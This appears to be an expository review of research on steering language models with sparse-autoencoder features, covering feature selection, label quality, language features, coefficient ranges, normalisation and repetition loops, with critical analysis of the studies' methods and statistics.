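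Selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence could still find good steering features, because it removes those that do almost nothing. In Shafran and Geva's terms, a change in confidence is a rough sign of a feature's capacity, but not of its alignment with the concept's tokens. If SAE features steer badly mainly because of low capacity, removing low-capacity features should raise the average steering score without any check on alignment. This would work only if the remaining features usually promoted something close to their labels. Khan and colleagues used a similar idea when they discarded features that barely changed the model's predictions.

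The measure also doesn't need a list of tokens to represent the concept, which could be an advantage over the output score for broad concepts that many words can express.

However, parts of a model can change its confidence without promoting any concept. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that adjust how closely the model's prediction matches the overall frequency of tokens in text. The model is generally less certain when the match is closer. An SAE feature with the same effect could rank high on Delta Token Confidence but be useless for steering. Wang and colleagues report that selection barely changed ratings for relevance to the request, so the selected features don't seem to pull answers off topic, although those ratings don't measure coherence.

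### How much the selection improves steering

Wang and colleagues compared the average steering scores with no selection, with selection by output score and with their own method.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Delta Token Confidence averages 0.339 across the three models, about 30% higher than the output score's average of 0.260. The gain is 41% in Gemma 2 2B, 37% in Qwen and 13% in Gemma 2 9B.

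The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score. Wang and colleagues don't explain the calculation, but the figure matches the difference between two average improvements over no selection. Their method raised the steering score by 146.28%, 132.89% and 103.73% in the three models, an average of 127.63%. Selection by output score raised it by 74.87%, 70.43% and 80.03%, an average of 75.11%. The difference is 52.52 percentage points relative to the steering score without selection, not a 52.52% improvement over the output score.

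Even the 30% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues used the steering results to decide which group of features to keep. For each SAE, they could choose from up to 18 groups, some with only one feature. They don't describe a separate test set for making this choice.

Keeping the best result can produce a large gain even if the ranking is useless. Suppose 15% of an SAE's features have a steering score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, so the average is 0.15. Picking two features at random and keeping the better one would raise the average to $1 - 0.85^2 \approx 0.28$. Real scores are less extreme, but Wang and colleagues had many more groups to choose from. Their published results don't show how much of the gain comes from the ranking and how much from keeping the best group.

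The comparison with the output score may have the same problem. Wang and colleagues used groups of the same size for both methods. If they chose the size that worked best for Delta Token Confidence, only their own method benefited.

Across all 90 SAEs, the average difference between the two methods was 0.079, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.131. The interval reflects variation between SAEs but doesn't correct for choosing the best group. Wang and colleagues write that Delta Token Confidence is consistently better across architectures, but the output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and architecture. For Gated SAEs in Gemma 2 9B, the output score achieved 0.389, compared with 0.143 for Delta Token Confidence.

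They also tried $k = 3$, 5 and 10 on the two smaller models and kept $k = 1$ because it gave the best steering scores. All four values did better than the output score, but in no clear order. For example, $k = 5$ was second best in Gemma and worst in Qwen.

### Interpretability and the gain from selection

In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues also compared each SAE's interpretability score with its percentage gain from selection. Kendall's coefficient was −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. This shows only that more interpretable SAEs did not gain detectably more or less from this selection method than less interpretable ones. The interval makes a strong association unlikely, but a weak one in either direction is still possible.

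Wang and colleagues suggest that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But their interpretability score here is the average over 100 random features, not the selected ones. Percentage gains also tend to be larger for SAEs with low initial steering scores, which were more often the less interpretable ones. This would push the coefficient down even if selection raised every SAE's steering score by the same amount.

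In the final version, Wang and colleagues replaced the percentage gain with the steering score after selection. The coefficient was then 0.082 (interval −0.056 to 0.224), compared with 0.298 before selection. Some of this drop may be due to noise, because a score from a handful of features is less reliable than one from 100. A more direct test would compare interpretability and steering scores feature by feature within the selected groups.

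## Better labels as a rival explanation

A steering test scores a feature by how well the steered text matches the feature's label. If the label is wrong, amplifying the feature can change the text a great deal and still score zero, because the label describes a different change. Wu and colleagues thought this explained some of the poor SAE scores in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen have since made the most detailed case for it.

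A feature can fail a steering test because its label misdescribes the texts that activate it, as when a feature for legal reasoning is labelled "pursuant". Correcting the label could then turn the failure into a success without changing the feature. But a feature can also fail when its label describes those texts accurately, as with the tourism feature that promotes "Malibu". Rewriting that label to fit the output would also raise the steering score, even though the feature would still promote something other than what it detects. A higher score after relabelling therefore doesn't show whether features that detect a concept well can also steer text toward it.

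### Steered text that misses its label

In some of the answers that Jørgensen and Hansen publish, amplifying a feature visibly changed the text, but the AxBench judge still gave the answer 0 for the concept. For one, they amplified a feature labelled "cavalry" while the model rewrote the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat", and the answer began with a horse that was ready to eat. For another, a feature labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth.

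Sometimes the label seems fine and the judge is at fault. With a feature for ornithology amplified, the model wrote that Walt Disney started life as a plain-looking bird and grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge also gave that answer a 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than the judge on some ratings. But we can't tell from these examples how common such errors are, and the "cavalry" and "training" answers come from a list of the judge's failures.

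A label may also fit a feature at one steering coefficient but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Amplifying it reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, when it should have increased it, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

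Their example from Gemma 2 2B is cleaner. When the experimenters subtracted the feature, using a negative coefficient, the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, and 88.9% of the answers stayed free of heavy repetition. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. The switch to "we" is unexpected, but because it came from subtracting the feature, it doesn't show that amplifying the feature would produce something other than disclaimers.

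Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches and found no other coherent one. They attribute this to the text becoming incoherent at the coefficients where the voice changes. They used random directions of matched size to test a different effect, the damage from steering with three features at once.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen look for single features that predict topic tags chosen by people, instead of using labels written by a language model. The tags, such as "baseball", are ones that users added to their own posts on 11 forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

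For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The feature predicts a tag if this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which they choose separately for each pair of feature and tag from the values 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. They then score the predictions with a calibrated version of F1, a common measure that penalises both missed posts and false alarms:

$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

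Here $TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature flags, $FP$ the number of untagged posts it flags, $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses, and $\pi$ the share of posts with the tag. Ordinary F1 has $w = 1$ and depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The calibrated score is the F1 that the feature would get if the tag appeared on a fixed share $\pi_0 = 0.001$ of posts.

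Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature flags 120 of them along with 10 untagged posts. Its ordinary F1 is $240/(240 + 10 + 80) \approx 0.73$. With $\pi = 0.02$, the weight $w$ is about 20.4, and the calibrated score is $240/(240 + 204 + 80) \approx 0.46$. The calibrated score weights each false alarm about 20 times as heavily as a miss. This favours high thresholds, at which a feature flags only posts where it is active much of the time. Jørgensen and Hansen think this works well because people often mention a topic in passing without tagging it.

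Finally, they drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs.

The pipeline tends to select a different kind of feature than SAE-A does, the AxBench variant that ranked features by their highest activation anywhere in a text. Even the pipeline's lowest threshold requires a feature to be active on more than one token in 20, which a feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball could easily meet but a feature for one rare word almost never would.

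### Scores close to LoRA

The steering experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, tried 20 clamping values per feature, and scored the results with AxBench's three ratings. With tags from several of the forums, the features steered less well than prompting but about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, which had scored three to four times as high as plain SAE features.

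To check whether their procedure caused the gain, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the choice of instructions or coefficients can't explain much of the improvement. The random features came from less sparse SAEs than the selected ones, but in a separate comparison, sparsity made little difference.

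AxBench seems to have tuned the coefficient for each feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, although they say it used one coefficient for all features. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the coefficient "independently for every concept", and in the plain SAE method each concept has its own feature. The studies differ in the amount of data used for tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each coefficient from 15 answers instead of five, and averaged over repeated splits.

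The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench, where it had to steer towards concepts from Neuronpedia. Stack Exchange tags are probably easier. Prompting, which doesn't use features, also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia labels. LoRA might well have improved by a similar amount on the tags.

Prompting is a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same tags. On the concept rating alone, the gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed. If the tags had only been easier for the model and the judge to understand, both methods' ratings should have risen and the gap should have remained, although the maximum rating of 2 could have limited prompting's gain. Most of the remaining difference in the overall score must therefore come from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled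 damage" to the model.

### Choosing features or correcting labels

Removing the output-score filter, the only step that tests each candidate feature by amplifying it, lowered the steering scores modestly. Without the filter, the pipeline ranks features purely by how well their activations match a tag, and the features it selects still steer. This is the best evidence so far that selecting features by what they detect can work.

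However, it isn't entirely independent of steering, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose $\pi_0$ and the minimum of 50 posts by trying different values and comparing the concept ratings of the steered text. They report that the results are particularly sensitive to both. They did this tuning only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, leaving layer 17 and the other four forums for testing.

Jørgensen and Hansen also compared the selected features with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features steered better, even when the output score had played no part in choosing them. So some of the pipeline's success must come from which features it picks, and not only from the new labels. The selected features may also have had more accurate Neuronpedia labels, since a feature for a popular topic is easier to describe.

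The pipeline keeps only 50 pairs, although each SAE has about 131,000 features. Requiring a minimum number of posts also favours popular topics, which Jørgensen and Hansen think an SAE is more likely to learn because they come up often in its training data. SAE-A, by contrast, had to find a feature for each of AxBench's 500 concepts in every layer. Selecting features by activation may therefore work when one can choose whichever topics match a feature best, but fail when one needs a particular concept.

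A more direct test of the wrong-label explanation would relabel features without replacing any of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came close to this when they sampled features at random and wrote new labels based on each feature's effects. These labels matched the steered text only somewhat more often than activation-based labels did, so most of the shortfall remained. Some of it may be due to noise in the test and some to features that have no describable effect.

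SAELogits' *Results* describes a method that keeps AxBench's labels but replaces the features with ones whose promoted words match the concept. On AxBench's 500 concepts at layer 31 of the 9B model, it scored 0.351, two and a half times as much as plain SAE features. The chosen features included the one that the label originally described for only 31 of the 500 concepts. The method may have overlooked some of the other 469 that would have worked, but the results show that many of AxBench's labels describe something SAE features can produce, so shallow labels can't be the whole reason for the low scores.

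A relevant feature may also be too weak to use. SAELogits compares two features that both seem relevant to joy. One promotes words such as "appreciated", with an average logit of 18.3 for its top tokens, and steering with it made the text incoherent before it became joyful. The other promotes forms of "celebrate", with an average of 100, and steering with it produced a coherent story about a celebration.

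### Features for whole languages

Languages are a useful test case because their labels are rarely ambiguous. Researchers can find the features by comparing translations of the same sentences, and a simple classifier can check which language the model writes. If bad labels are the main obstacle to steering, language features should steer well.

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they picked the three features most active on each language relative to the other five. They asked the models to translate English sentences, without telling them the target language, while adding one of the features to the residual stream.

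The models wrote in the intended language 92% of the time on average across German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. When a prompt named the language, the figure was about 97%. Steering with language neurons (single neurons associated with a language) achieved only about 25%. The Llama results are notable because Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer the instruction-tuned version of that model well with features from the same collection of SAEs.

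The 92% is for the best feature in each case. Zwirner and colleagues used activation to narrow thousands of features per layer to three, which left 78 to 126 candidates per language in each model. They then steered with these candidates and reported the one with the best combination of language accuracy and translation quality. Features in later layers worked much better than those in earlier ones, so an accurate label wasn't enough if the feature was in an unsuitable layer.

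They compared the features with prompting and language neurons, neither of which shows what an arbitrary feature would do. The missing comparison matters less here than in most steering experiments, because steering at random is very unlikely to make a model write German.

The steered models' translations had an average BLEU score of about 12, compared with 32 for prompting. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Zwirner and colleagues explain that the steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly but then continued with meaningless text.

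Steering made Llama answer English questions in a required language more often than prompting did. Llama answered in Spanish 80% of the time when steered, compared with 29% when prompted, and in Chinese 82% of the time, compared with 20%. The rates for German were nearly equal, at 38% with steering and 36% with prompting. Combining both methods raised the rates for all three languages to between 84% and 96%.

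Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, also chose three features per language by activation, this time in Gemma-3-12B. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests, not which language the model wrote in. Steering raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.8% on XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in nine languages, and by 4.1 and 7.8 percentage points on two other tests.

This is weaker evidence of steering than it looks. On XCOPA, the model chooses between the answers "A" and "B", and Wang and Koehn steered it at the last token of the prompt, after the last layer. If $h$ is the residual stream there and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output vectors of the two letters, with the fixed weights of the final normalisation included, the steered model picks "A" whenever

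$$h \cdot (u_A - u_B) + \alpha\, v \cdot (u_A - u_B) > 0$$

The steering vector $v$ and the coefficient $\alpha$ are the same for every question in a language, so the second term is a constant and steering moves the cut-off between the two letters by a fixed amount. This can help a model that picks one letter too often, but it adds no information about any particular question. The unsteered accuracy is 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so such a correction could raise it a lot.

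The controls don't rule out this explanation. One rescaled $h$, which can't change the sign of $h \cdot (u_A - u_B)$, so it couldn't have affected the answers. Another steered with individual entries of the residual stream, which produced much smaller gains than the features did. A random vector with a tuned coefficient would have been a better test. Steering at layer 6 worked about as well on the validation questions, and a change made there could have affected the answers in other ways through the later layers. But a method that shifted the activations towards English also beat the target-language features on two of the three tests, so the gains may have little to do with strengthening the target language.

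### Steering in Qwen-Scope

Few AI developers have published steering results for SAE features in their own models. Alibaba's Qwen Team did so in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which released SAEs for seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. In one demonstration, a model answering in English had slipped into Chinese, and suppressing a highly active Chinese-language feature removed the stray text. In another, amplifying a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These are single examples chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such steering works.

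The team also measured the effect of suppressing language features. In five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, a Chinese-language feature became gradually more active over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting its direction just before the switch made switching less common, and larger coefficients had a greater effect. Subtracting the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect, which shows that the effect is specific to the feature. Most of these studies lack this kind of control. However, suppressing a language that is about to appear is a different task from introducing a language the model was not about to use.

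A second experiment tested features for endless repetition, which the team found by comparing activations at the first and last occurrence of the same token in texts where Qwen3-8B had got stuck in a loop. Amplifying these features made normal text repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in texts prone to it. The amplification result means little without a random feature for comparison, because almost any direction makes a model repeat itself when amplified enough. The suppression result is more convincing, since there is no obvious reason why steering along an arbitrary direction would stop a loop.

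The label for these features was too narrow. *Qwen-Scope* reports that they were also highly active during harmless repetition, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a question or when the model copied the options of a multiple-choice test. Someone who relied on the original label might suppress the features to prevent loops and find that the model had also become worse at quoting.

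## How far a feature can be amplified before the text breaks down

Even a feature with an accurate label steers a model's text only within a limited range of coefficients. Below that range the text hardly changes, and above it the text stops addressing the request, becomes repetitive or turns into nonsense. If a feature promotes its concept only weakly, the coefficient it needs may be high enough to ruin the text.

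### From no effect to nonsense

Wu and colleagues published some answers that show these stages. They asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection while using a direction from their method, ReFT-r1, to steer it towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. At 0.2 times the direction's highest recorded activation, the model compared natural selection to a playground, and the judge found no sign of the concept. At 1.0 times, it described a meadow full of colourful birds whose calls bring joy, and it still mentioned evolution. At 1.2 times, it wrote about picnics, laughter and friendship, and did not discuss natural selection.

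An SAE feature for the same concept produced stranger text. With the feature set to 4 times its highest activation, the model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the attendees for their enthusiasm.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for each method, from 0.2 to 5 times the highest activation. As the coefficient rose, the average rating for relevance to the request fell steadily for every method. The concept rating mostly kept rising at the later layer of each model, but at the earlier layer it rose and then fell. Since the concept rating ignores coherence, the fall at the earlier layer probably means the concept itself was disappearing from the text.

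Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this pattern with a simplified model in which steering changes each token's logit at a constant rate. If token $z$ starts with logit $\ell_z$ and gains $m_z$ for each unit of the coefficient, its probability is

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{e^{\ell_z + \alpha m_z}}{\sum_y e^{\ell_y + \alpha m_y}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_z = m_z - \sum_y p_y\, m_y$$

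The second formula compares the token's rate with the probability-weighted average rate. A token becomes more probable only while its rate is above that average. Steering moves probability towards the tokens with the highest rates. This raises the average, so most tokens eventually fall below it.

Suppose the next word can only be "dinner", "fog" or "bridge", with starting logits of 4, 2 and 0. Each unit of steering along a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge adds 0, 1 and 2 to these logits, respectively.

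| Next word | Rate | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinner | 0 | 87% | 33% | 2% |
| fog | 1 | 12% | 33% | 12% |
| bridge | 2 | 2% | 33% | 87% |

Steering raises the logit of "fog" throughout, but the probability of "fog" rises only at first and then falls as "bridge" becomes more probable. At a high enough coefficient, the model writes "bridge" every time. A readable sentence about the bridge also needs words such as "the" and "over", which become less probable too.

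Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower coefficients than those of the concept's own tokens. This leaves a range of coefficients in which the concept is already prominent but probability isn't yet concentrated on one or two words. The peaks come at different coefficients in different contexts, so a coefficient that suits one prompt may be too low or too high for another. Their simplified model has no layers between the steered vector and the logits, and it treats each concept as a separate set of tokens. But they tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall in token probabilities.

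### Why normalisation limits the effect

Real transformers also limit amplification because they rescale the residual stream to a roughly fixed size before each layer, so adding a steering vector shrinks the original content that the layer receives.

Suppose the original activation $x$ has length 1 and the added vector is perpendicular to it, with length $r$. Perpendicular is a reasonable assumption, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to it. By Pythagoras's theorem the sum has length $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so after rescaling to length 1 the two parts have lengths

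$$\text{original} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \text{added} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

| Length of the added vector | Original content after rescaling | Added vector after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Half the activation's length | 89% | 45% |
| Equal | 71% | 71% |
| Double | 45% | 89% |
| Ten times | 10% | 99.5% |

The percentages in a row don't add up to 100 because the two parts are at right angles, so the squares of the percentages, written as fractions, add up to 1.

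Increasing the added vector's length from equal to the activation's to double it raises the added vector's part of the rescaled vector by only about a quarter, while the original content's part shrinks by more than a third. Suppose a feature's effect on its concept's logits is proportional to its part of the rescaled vector. A feature whose effect is too small at equal length can then gain at most another 41% from a larger coefficient, and getting close to that maximum would remove nearly everything the model had computed about the prompt. A feature that moves the logits strongly can steer the text at 0.3 or 0.4 times the activation's length, where the original content is almost intact.

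A long steering vector also reduces the effect of the later layers. Each layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input but adds its output to the stream itself, which stays long. That output doesn't grow with the stream, so when steering has made the stream 2.2 times as long, as in the third row, an update of the usual size changes its direction less than half as much. With an extreme coefficient, the later layers have little effect, and the logits are close to those that the logit lens gives for the decoder direction alone. The model then repeats the feature's top token whatever the prompt, much as the "hair" feature eventually produced only "hair".

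### How repetition reinforces itself

The effects described so far concern a single prediction. When the model writes a whole answer, the text it has already written becomes part of its input, and language models tend to continue repetitions in their input.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) shows this without steering. When the experimenters repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input, the model's probability of writing "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating one token was enough to start the process. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the effect is stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

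The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the behaviour to induction heads, parts of the attention layers that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Certain neurons in the MLP layers then amplify the copying.

Steering encourages repetition loops because it pushes the residual stream the same way at every token. This keeps favouring the same few words, so the model is likely to repeat one of them early on, and each repetition makes the next more probable. This could explain why text sometimes collapses after a small increase in the coefficient, and why an answer can start well and then deteriorate, as happened with many of the translations produced by steering with language features. Tests based on one next-token prediction, such as the output score, can miss the problem entirely because it develops over many tokens.

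How soon a loop starts depends on how the model picks its tokens. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found strong self-reinforcement when a model always takes the most probable token, and much less when it draws tokens at random. A repetition penalty also reduces looping, by lowering the logits of tokens the model has already written. Wu and colleagues didn't use one in AxBench because they thought it didn't reflect how people normally use language models. The same feature might therefore tolerate a higher coefficient in a study that uses a repetition penalty.

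### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

In 2025, experimenters trying to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model measured the usable range for one feature in detail. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and chose the Eiffel Tower as the target. At layer 15 they found a feature whose strongest activations were all on references to the tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

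The right coefficient depended on the question. With a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. But when the experimenters asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict this dependence on context.

The experimenters then tried a range of coefficients on 50 requests, and a language model rated the answers on AxBench's three scales. At low coefficients, the answers were normal and didn't mention the tower. Over a narrow range in the middle, the concept rating rose while relevance and fluency dropped abruptly. Beyond that, all three ratings fell and the steered model wrote strings of "E E E E". The best coefficient was about half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's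 highest activation.

In the normalisation example, adding a vector half the activation's length leaves about 89% of the original content. The text was therefore close to breaking down while most of that content remained, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. Repetition probably caused much of the loss in quality, since the share of repeated three-word sequences had a correlation of about −0.9 with both fluency and relevance.

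On 400 other requests, answers steered with the best coefficient averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. A model prompted to mention the tower in every answer scored 1.55 for fluency. The overall steering scores were 0.44 for the feature and 1.67 for the prompt. The harmonic mean of the feature's three averages would be 1.00, so the 0.44 means that different answers often failed on different ratings. Some mentioned the tower but were unreadable, while others were readable but didn't mention it. This is hard to avoid when every request uses the same coefficient.

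Several changes helped a little:

- Clamping the feature, instead of adding its direction, raised the concept rating without lowering the others.
- A mild repetition penalty, together with less random sampling, made the answers more fluent.
- Steering with two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in up to four layers, was only slightly better than steering with one, even though the experimenters searched for the best combination of coefficients.

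Clamping worked better than adding in the Eiffel Tower experiment but worse in AxBench, where clamping SAE features gave an average steering score of 0.088, compared with 0.165 for adding them. The Eiffel Tower experiment tested only one concept, so it is weak evidence that clamping is better in general. The best operation may well depend on the model or the feature.

Anthropic clamped its Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest activation and still got readable text. In Llama, anything above about four times the highest activation almost always produced gibberish. The results may differ because a feature's highest activation is a poor unit of measurement. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest activation was about a third of the length of a typical activation vector at its layer, so at ten times that strength, the added vector would have been more than three times as long as a typical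 one. If the bridge feature's highest activation was much smaller relative to Claude's residual stream, the same multiple would have changed the stream proportionally much less.

### Coherence in comparisons of methods

Researchers had noticed the trade-off between steering and coherence before AxBench. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco. To compare methods whose coefficients have different units, they measured how far each intervention moved the activation, as a fraction of its original length:

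$$\text{edit distance} = \frac{\lVert x' - x\rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

SAE features, probes and difference-in-means vectors all needed much larger edits than directions derived from the logit lens, which start from the output vector of a word such as "yoga". In Gemma 2 2B, an SAE feature with an edit distance of 0.9 produced a passable story about "a yoga class in a tree". At 1.2, the model wrote about a yoga practice sequence "that is a sequence that is a sequence". Every method ended in repetition, but only the logit lens and its variant, the tuned lens, made the models repeat words related to yoga. With the other methods, the models repeated ordinary phrases, so text can collapse even when it contains hardly any of the concept.

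The distances for SAE features are somewhat inflated because Bhalla and colleagues replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. In Gemma 2 2B, this moved the activation by 0.38 of its length before any amplification. They also measured success by whether the topic word appears in the text, which favours directions built from that word.

Edit distance was a poor guide to how much the text would break down. Directions from the two lenses reduced coherence sharply even at small distances, while the other methods reduced it more gradually. If the output is very sensitive to a direction, a small push along it can both steer the text and break it. It is more useful to compare how often each method succeeds at a given level of coherence. The lens directions were the best of the steering methods by this measure, succeeding about 50% to 60%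 of the time while coherence stayed within one point of the unsteered average, but prompting did better.

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, also made text less coherent in a small test. The tool takes a plain-English request, such as "be creative", and selects several SAE features and how much to amplify each one. It lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, across ten requests with 30 prompts each, in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Adding the request to the prompt instead caused no such loss and changed the model's behaviour at least as much in most cases. Using both changed behaviour the most but didn't recover the lost coherence. In one failure, steering for creativity turned a story about a magical forest into a string of phrases such as "ideas magical ideas forest ideas". The test was a week-long project with a single language-model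 judge, so the figures are rough.

### The smallest coefficient that works

The usual way to find a feature's usable range is to try one coefficient after another. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether the SAE's weights could predict where the range begins for their refusal features. A feature's minimum coefficient is again the smallest one that adds 10 percentage points to the refusal rate:

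$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : R(\alpha) - R(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

$R(\alpha)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. The coefficients tested were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

They also measured each feature's neighbour density, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 closest decoder directions. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between density and the minimum coefficient. A negative value means features with closer neighbours tend to need smaller coefficients. The last two columns leave out features that never reached the threshold.

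| Model and layer | Features | Never reached the threshold | Median minimum coefficient | Rank correlation with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | 5 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 | −0.220 |

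Khan and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlap between directions. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also moves the stream by 2 units along the other. When a feature's neighbours also promote refusal, they add to the effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the refusal features as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

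This suggests that crowding helps only if the neighbouring features promote the same thing. A feature for one particular bridge might have neighbours for other bridges, and the overlap could make the text less specific. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so nobody knows whether features in crowded areas cause more of them.

Density predicted the minimum coefficient better than a small trial of steering did. In a wider SAE for the 2B model, with about 65,000 features, the minimum coefficient had a correlation of −0.435 with density and −0.339 with the change in refusals when steering with a coefficient of 1. Density can be computed without any steering, so it could help decide which features to try first.

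Density can't replace the trials, however. When Khan and colleagues used density and two related measures to predict the minimum coefficient for held-out features, the predictions explained at most 7% of the variance and were sometimes worse than guessing the average. This is partly because the coefficients are so coarse. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5.

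The relationship disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model, where the typical activation is about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22. Khan and colleagues scale the push by that length, so the same coefficients produced a much stronger push and the text often collapsed. In Qwen3-8B, features in crowded areas were more likely never to reach the threshold, the opposite of the pattern in the other models. Among the features that did reach it, density had no predictive value.

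The results also cover only features that passed Khan and colleagues' initial filters. Among all of an SAE's features, many more would presumably never reach the threshold, and crowding might not predict which ones.

Refusals were also hard to measure. The keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of them, although 97.9% of the answers it marked as refusals were refusals. It agreed with an independent judge on 78% of a sample of 160 answers, but on only 60% of those at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, where many answers had become repetitive. Khan and colleagues removed the worst answers (about 24% at layer 20) before computing the refusal rate. If steering ruined a larger share of ordinary answers than of refusals, the refusal rate among the remaining answers would rise even if the feature had no effect on refusal.

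They interpret the 46% at layer 36 of the 9B model as features that need a coefficient above 20. Subtracting these features lowered the refusal rate substantially, so they do affect refusal. But if many answers have already broken down at 20, a higher coefficient is unlikely to produce readable refusals. Such a feature may have no usable range of coefficients. To find out, one would have to measure both the coefficient at which steering begins to work and the one at which the text breaks down for each feature.

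### Steering only some of the tokens

Nearly all of these experiments change the activations at every token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether that is necessary. At each token $t$, their method adds the steering vector $v$ with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the stream alone:

$$x_t' = x_t + m_t\,\alpha\, v, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

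The vector combines the ten SAE features that best separate texts with the target quality from neutral ones. It was used to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B less toxic, and to make them express fear or sadness. The coefficient was chosen once, with every token steered, and stayed the same for all values of $p$.

In Llama, steering half of the tokens preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70% preserved over 75% of the effect for the two emotions. The tasks differed more in Gemma. The fear column gives the average rise in the probability that a classifier assigns to fear.

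| Share of tokens steered, Gemma 2 2B | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 70% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 90% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

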